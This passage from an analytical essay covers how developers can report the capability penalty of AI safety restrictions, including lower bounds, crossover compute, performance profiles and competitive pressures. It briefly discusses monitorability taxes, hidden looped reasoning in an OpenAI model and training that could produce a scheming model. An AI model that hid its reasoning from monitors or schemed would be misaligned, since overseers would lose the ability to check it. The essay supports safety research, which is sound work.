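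Researchers can also publish forecasts before a larger run. In the example, after runs up to 10^24 FLOP, the two explanations' forecasts for the restricted recipe at 10^25 FLOP differ by 0.010 nats. That is at least five times the variation between seeds in the *LeRoPE* experiments, but the larger run would take about 2.8 million GPU-hours. A similar test for reinforcement learning would take much less compute. If the run with coding problems continued to 16,000 GPU-hours, the forecasts on AIME 2024 would differ by 12 points.

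Young's test would need models of several widths. The five *LeRoPE* models range in width from 512 to 2,560, and over that range the accidental part of the tax should fall to a fifth of its value at the smallest width. Training all five once takes about 9.5 × 10^20 FLOP, or roughly 260 GPU-hours, and alignment training and measuring directions would add to this. Training a model twice as wide as the largest, with depth and training text increased in step, would take about 60 times as much compute as the largest. Using families of openly released models would take less compute to reach greater widths, but their members often differ in training data as well as size. The *LeRoPE* models may also be too weak at chemistry or persuasive writing to test the cases where Young expects the tax to be permanent.

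## What to report when no finite multiple exists

A developer will often have to decide on a restriction before anyone has run the experiments that could show whether its penalty is permanent. If the extra-compute multiple has no finite value, or no one can estimate it, the developer needs another way to describe the penalty.

To compare the options, consider again the hypothetical restricted recipe with a gap of 0.10. Suppose a developer has trained both recipes at every power of ten from 10^22 to 10^25 FLOP and is planning a run of 10^27 FLOP, which is beyond the crossover compute of 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP.

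### Easier targets and lower bounds

The developer can still report a multiple for a less demanding target. Similarly, to compare optimisation algorithms, which search for the lowest value of a function, Hansen, Auger and colleagues (2016) recommend in *COCO* fixing a target and counting the steps each algorithm takes to reach it. They can set targets by choosing several step budgets and recording what a reference algorithm achieves with each, since sensible budgets are easier to choose than sensible target values.

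For a restriction, the target could be the loss of the unrestricted model trained with 10^24 FLOP. The restricted recipe needs 51 times as much compute to match it, which is useful to know if the developer needs a model no better than that. But someone who wanted to make the penalty look small could choose the loss of the unrestricted model trained with 10^22 FLOP, which the restricted recipe can match with only 5.2 times as much compute. Neither figure supports any conclusion about harder targets.

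The figure of 51 is also an extrapolation. The largest restricted run used ten times as much compute as the target model and did not match it, so the runs show only that the multiple is more than 10. When a run misses its target, Hansen and colleagues similarly leave the runtime undefined but keep the number of steps tried as a lower bound. Davidson and colleagues often report lower bounds too. If a small model with a technique outperforms a larger one without it, the gain is at least the ratio of the larger model's training compute to the smaller model's.

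A bound doesn't need a fitted curve, so it is the safest of these figures to publish. But it depends on how large a run the developer tried, and would have been only "more than 1" if the restricted runs had stopped at 10^24 FLOP. A bound of "more than 10" also doesn't distinguish a recipe that needs 25 times the compute from one that can never reach the target.

### The crossover compute and the gap between ceilings

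The crossover compute is the easiest figure to compare with a planned budget. Here the 10^27 FLOP run is above the crossover, so no multiple exists. But calculating the crossover requires an estimate of both ceilings, and small errors in those estimates can change it a lot. If the true gap is between 0.08 and 0.12, the crossover could be anywhere from 5 × 10^25 to 7 × 10^26 FLOP. The figure also needs updating whenever the unrestricted recipe improves. And a developer could wrongly conclude that extra compute is a practical remedy at any budget below the crossover, when the multiple at 10^26 FLOP is already 15 million.

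The gap between the ceilings needs the same estimates but is less sensitive to errors in them, and it doesn't change when both recipes become more efficient. However, few people can judge whether a gap of 0.10 nats is large. Hansen and colleagues raise the same objection to comparing algorithms by the quality of their results, since nobody knows in advance how much harder it is to get a result twice as good.

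A percentage is easier to understand. The developer could report the share of the unrestricted recipe's improvement that the restricted recipe keeps, but this depends heavily on the starting point:

| Starting point | Share of the improvement kept at 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|
| Random guessing among 50,000 tokens | 99% |
| Unrestricted model trained with 10^22 FLOP | 73% |
| Unrestricted model trained with 10^25 FLOP | −27% |

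The last share is negative because the restricted model would be worse than an unrestricted model trained with a hundredth of the compute. If the developer's current product is that unrestricted model, the third row is the most relevant, since customers would see the new model as worse than the one they already have. The first row is almost meaningless, because nearly any trained model is far better than random guessing.

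### Equivalents in data and time

When a restriction limits the training text, the developer may be able to report how much more text would make up for the loss, as in the experiments with 200 million tokens. Suppose the gap of 0.10 arises because the developer trains only on approved text, and the gap shrinks in proportion to the amount of that text raised to the power −0.24. Halving the gap then takes about 18 times as much text. With that much text, a finite multiple would exist at 10^27 FLOP, but it would be about 1,000. Reporting the data equivalent without the compute needed alongside it can therefore mislead, and the data equivalent is of little use if the extra text doesn't exist.

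A slowdown is easier to picture as a lag in calendar time. At 10^27 FLOP the slowdown is about 230, so the restricted model performs as well as an unrestricted one trained with 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP. If training compute quadruples every year and training recipes stay the same, unrestricted models reached that level about 3.9 years earlier. If recipes also become three times more efficient each year, the lag is 2.2 years.

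A lag can mislead readers because it sounds like a delay that will end. In the example it never ends, and under the first assumption it is growing by nearly seven months a year at 10^27 FLOP. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* suggests another time-based figure, the percentage by which a safety measure slows the developer's progress towards its goals. If progress is measured as the logarithm of the compute an unrestricted recipe would need to reach the same loss, the restriction slows progress by 39 percent at 10^25 FLOP and 57 percent at 10^27. The slowdown approaches 100 percent as compute grows, so a single percentage also needs a date or compute budget.

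### Why an average hides a missing capability

None of these figures shows which capabilities the restriction affects, so the developer also needs a separate figure for each capability. Averaging these separate figures does not work when one of the multiples is infinite.

Suppose a restriction has multiples of 1, 1.1, 1.3 and 2 on four capabilities and no finite multiple on a fifth. The average then depends on what the developer does with the fifth:

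| Treatment of the fifth capability | Mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it out | 1.35 | 1.3 |
| Count it as 100 | 21 | 3.1 |
| Count it as 1,000 | 201 | 4.9 |
| Count it as 1 million | 200,001 | 20 |
| Count it as infinite | Infinite | Infinite |

Counting the fifth multiple as infinite is accurate but uninformative, because the average would be infinite whether the restriction removed one capability or all five. Replacing it with a large number makes the average depend on an arbitrary choice, and makes it look as if more training compute could recover the lost capability.

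Leaving out the fifth capability can even reverse a comparison. Suppose a second restriction has the same multiples on the first four capabilities and a multiple of 50 on the fifth. Its mean is 11, far worse than the first restriction's 1.35, even though only the second restriction lets a model match the unrestricted one on all five capabilities with enough compute. The median stays finite but is 1.3 for both restrictions.

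Dolan and Moré, in *Benchmarking Optimization Software with Performance Profiles*, describe the same problem with averages of computing time. Leaving out every problem that some program failed to solve biases the results against the most reliable programs, and a penalty for failure requires a subjective choice. Their alternative is a performance profile, which for a restriction would be

ρ(τ) = the share of capabilities whose multiple is at most τ

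In the example, ρ is 20 percent at τ = 1 and rises to 80 percent at τ = 2. It stays there for all larger τ, so the missing capability remains visible. *Best practices for comparing optimization algorithms* (2017) records failures as infinite, which causes no problem here because the profile counts multiples instead of adding them.

One problem has little influence on a profile covering many. Dolan and Moré consider this an advantage, but it is a drawback for a safety restriction. With 100 capabilities, losing one completely lowers the profile by only one percentage point, even if customers want that one most. A developer who publishes a profile should therefore also name every capability that has no finite multiple.

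### A model report

For the example, suppose the whole gap comes from a withheld domain that makes up 10 percent of all text. The restricted model's loss is 1 nat higher there and unchanged elsewhere. A short report on the planned run could look like this:

| Quantity | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Recipes compared | The same recipe with and without the restriction, 10^22 to 10^25 FLOP | Measured |
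| Slowdown on other text | 1 | Measured |
| Slowdown on the withheld domain at 10^25 FLOP | More than 1,000 | Measured bound |
| Slowdown on all text at 10^25 FLOP | 26 | Interpolated |
| Extra compute to match the unrestricted 10^24 FLOP model on all text | More than 10 times; best estimate 51 | Measured bound; extrapolated |
| Extra compute to match an unrestricted 10^27 FLOP model on all text | No finite multiple | Extrapolated |
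| Gap between ceilings on all text | 0.10 nats (0.08 to 0.12) | Extrapolated |
| Crossover compute on all text | 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP (5 × 10^25 to 7 × 10^26) | Extrapolated |
| Lag on all text at 10^27 FLOP | 3.9 years and growing | Assumes compute quadruples yearly |

The separate slowdowns near the top matter most. A developer who has no use for the withheld domain loses nothing, so the 3.9-year lag is irrelevant to them. If the domain is essential to the product, the lag greatly understates the problem. The bound of 1,000 comes from the smallest unrestricted model, which does better on the withheld domain than the largest restricted one.

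Outsiders would struggle to check such a report because it relies on unpublished training runs. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) addresses a related problem, how companies trade performance against the ability to follow a model's reasoning. Under the proposal, companies would publish their policy on that trade-off and let outside experts check the evidence and run their own experiments. The checks would cover internal prototypes at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. A company could submit its restricted and unrestricted curves to the same kind of review.

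### Would a developer adopt such a restriction?

Some people would regard a report of "no finite multiple" as the end of the matter. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Beyond the crossover, the restricted model is worse than an unrestricted one, however much compute its developer adds.
2. At least one rival will train a comparable model without the restriction.
3. Customers will choose the better model.
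4. A developer who expects to lose those customers will not adopt the restriction.

*Can the safety tax be highly concentrated*, a 2026 forum post, describes the usual version of this objection, in which a company that bears a large alignment tax is undercut by one that doesn't. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* gives a possible example. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with more conservative safeguards than its rivals Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, which were more widely adopted. But the products also differed in other ways, so the safeguards may not have been the reason.

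The first premise applies only beyond the crossover. Below it, the developer needs a finite multiple of compute, but that multiple is small only at budgets far below the crossover. With curves like those in the example, the multiple is less than 2 only when the budget is at least about 3 million times smaller than the crossover compute, whatever the size of the gap. At a budget 2,600 times smaller, the multiple is already 10. This reply therefore works for small gaps, such as a gap of 0.01, where the multiple for a run of 10^27 FLOP is only about 2.5.

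Budgets also grow. If they quadruple every year, a developer who now needs a compute multiple of 2 will reach the crossover in less than 11 years. In the main example, a developer with a budget of 10^25 FLOP would reach it in about two years. A restriction that extra compute can offset today may therefore need an expiry date or a plan for raising its ceiling.

The third premise is that the best model wins. *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) calls a system performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as its rivals, cost-competitive if it is no more expensive to build and run, and date-competitive if its developer can have it ready about as soon. The first two resemble Hubinger's performance and training competitiveness. An extra-compute multiple measures a loss of cost-competitiveness, while a ceiling limits performance-competitiveness.

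How much the date, price and performance ceiling matter depends on the kind of competition. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, an AI system that reaches a certain level begins to improve so rapidly that its owner gains a decisive advantage, so the date matters most. Kokotajlo considers a group of methods that includes imitative amplification relatively weak on performance, but thinks this would not matter in that scenario because the methods could reach the required level. In another scenario, rival factions compete through strategy for almost a decade. The quality of their AI advisers matters far more than the price, and a ceiling would be a severe handicap. Kokotajlo offers these judgements as quick illustrations, not forecasts.

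A restricted recipe may be good enough for many products despite its ceiling, but the required capability can rise. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, considers the need for defences against other AI the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. The capability a defender needs depends on how capable the attackers are, so a fixed ceiling could become dangerous once attackers pass it.

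A developer might also avoid the ceiling by dividing the work. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* proposes reserving expensive, specialised agents for the less than 1 percent of tasks that carry catastrophic risk. If 1 percent of the work needed 100 times the compute, total compute would only about double. But this assumes that the safer agents can do the risky tasks given enough compute. If their ceiling is too low, the developer has to leave those tasks undone or give them to an unrestricted model, where it could do the most harm.

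Alternatively, the developer could keep the restricted model for general work and add the missing capability later. Watts and Sokol (2026), in *Monitorable-by-design architectures for a post-Astra world*, propose putting dangerous capabilities in separate modules that the developer can train later and switch off. They have not yet tested the design and acknowledge that the capabilities might leak into the rest of the model.

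Adding a capability is safest when it can be separated from the risk. If a filter for dangerous biology also removed some ordinary medicine, further training on medical text should restore it without much danger. But if a developer avoided long-horizon rewards because they might produce a scheming model, later training with those rewards would bring back the risk along with the performance.

### What developers have said they would accept

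The fourth premise is about what developers are willing to give up. Several have said they would accept some loss of capability, but without naming an amount. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, told Semafor that it will be necessary to give up some capability so that humans remain in control (Albergotti, 2025, *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*).

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that a smaller model that reasons for longer can be about as capable as a larger model that reasons briefly, while being easier to monitor. In exchange, the developer has to use more inference compute or accept slightly lower capability. OpenAI calls this a "monitorability tax" and expects that accepting it may become necessary. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, went further in September 2026, writing that the company would withhold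 further scaling on its own if needed. Such a pause would act as a temporary ceiling, but Pachocki doesn't say how long it would last.

Part of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses looped Transformers, a form of hidden reasoning, but OpenAI says it limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future* (Kahn, 2026) reports that studies have found looped models can match ordinary ones with 50 to 90 percent less computing power. Giving up looping entirely could therefore mean using 2 to 10 times as much, and OpenAI seems to have accepted part of that penalty. This is evidence that a developer will accept a finite compute penalty, but not that it would accept a permanent limit on capability.

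Competition could still undo the limit. Kahn quotes Kokotajlo's warning that other companies might go further even if OpenAI doesn't. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture* raises the possibility that OpenAI trained the model to use many loops and is only restricting the number for now. If so, OpenAI could increase the number with very little effort if competitors put pressure on it.

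Developers face pressure from other groups as well as customers. Redwood Research says developers have a limited "safety budget", the amount of usefulness they will sacrifice, which they would ideally use on the measures that reduce risk most for the usefulness lost. But it warns that regulators, employees and the public may push for other measures, so the size of the penalty is only one influence on what developers adopt. A restriction with no finite multiple could therefore gain support if it was easy to explain and verify.

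Governments might also accept a larger penalty than a company would. In an article from Stanford GSB (2026), the economist Charles Jones argues that even a 1 percent risk of catastrophe would justify measures with a large economic cost. US agencies generally value a statistical life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth about $100,000 per person. A government that accepted this reasoning could impose the same restriction on every developer it regulates, and customers could then get an unrestricted model only from a company it does not regulate.
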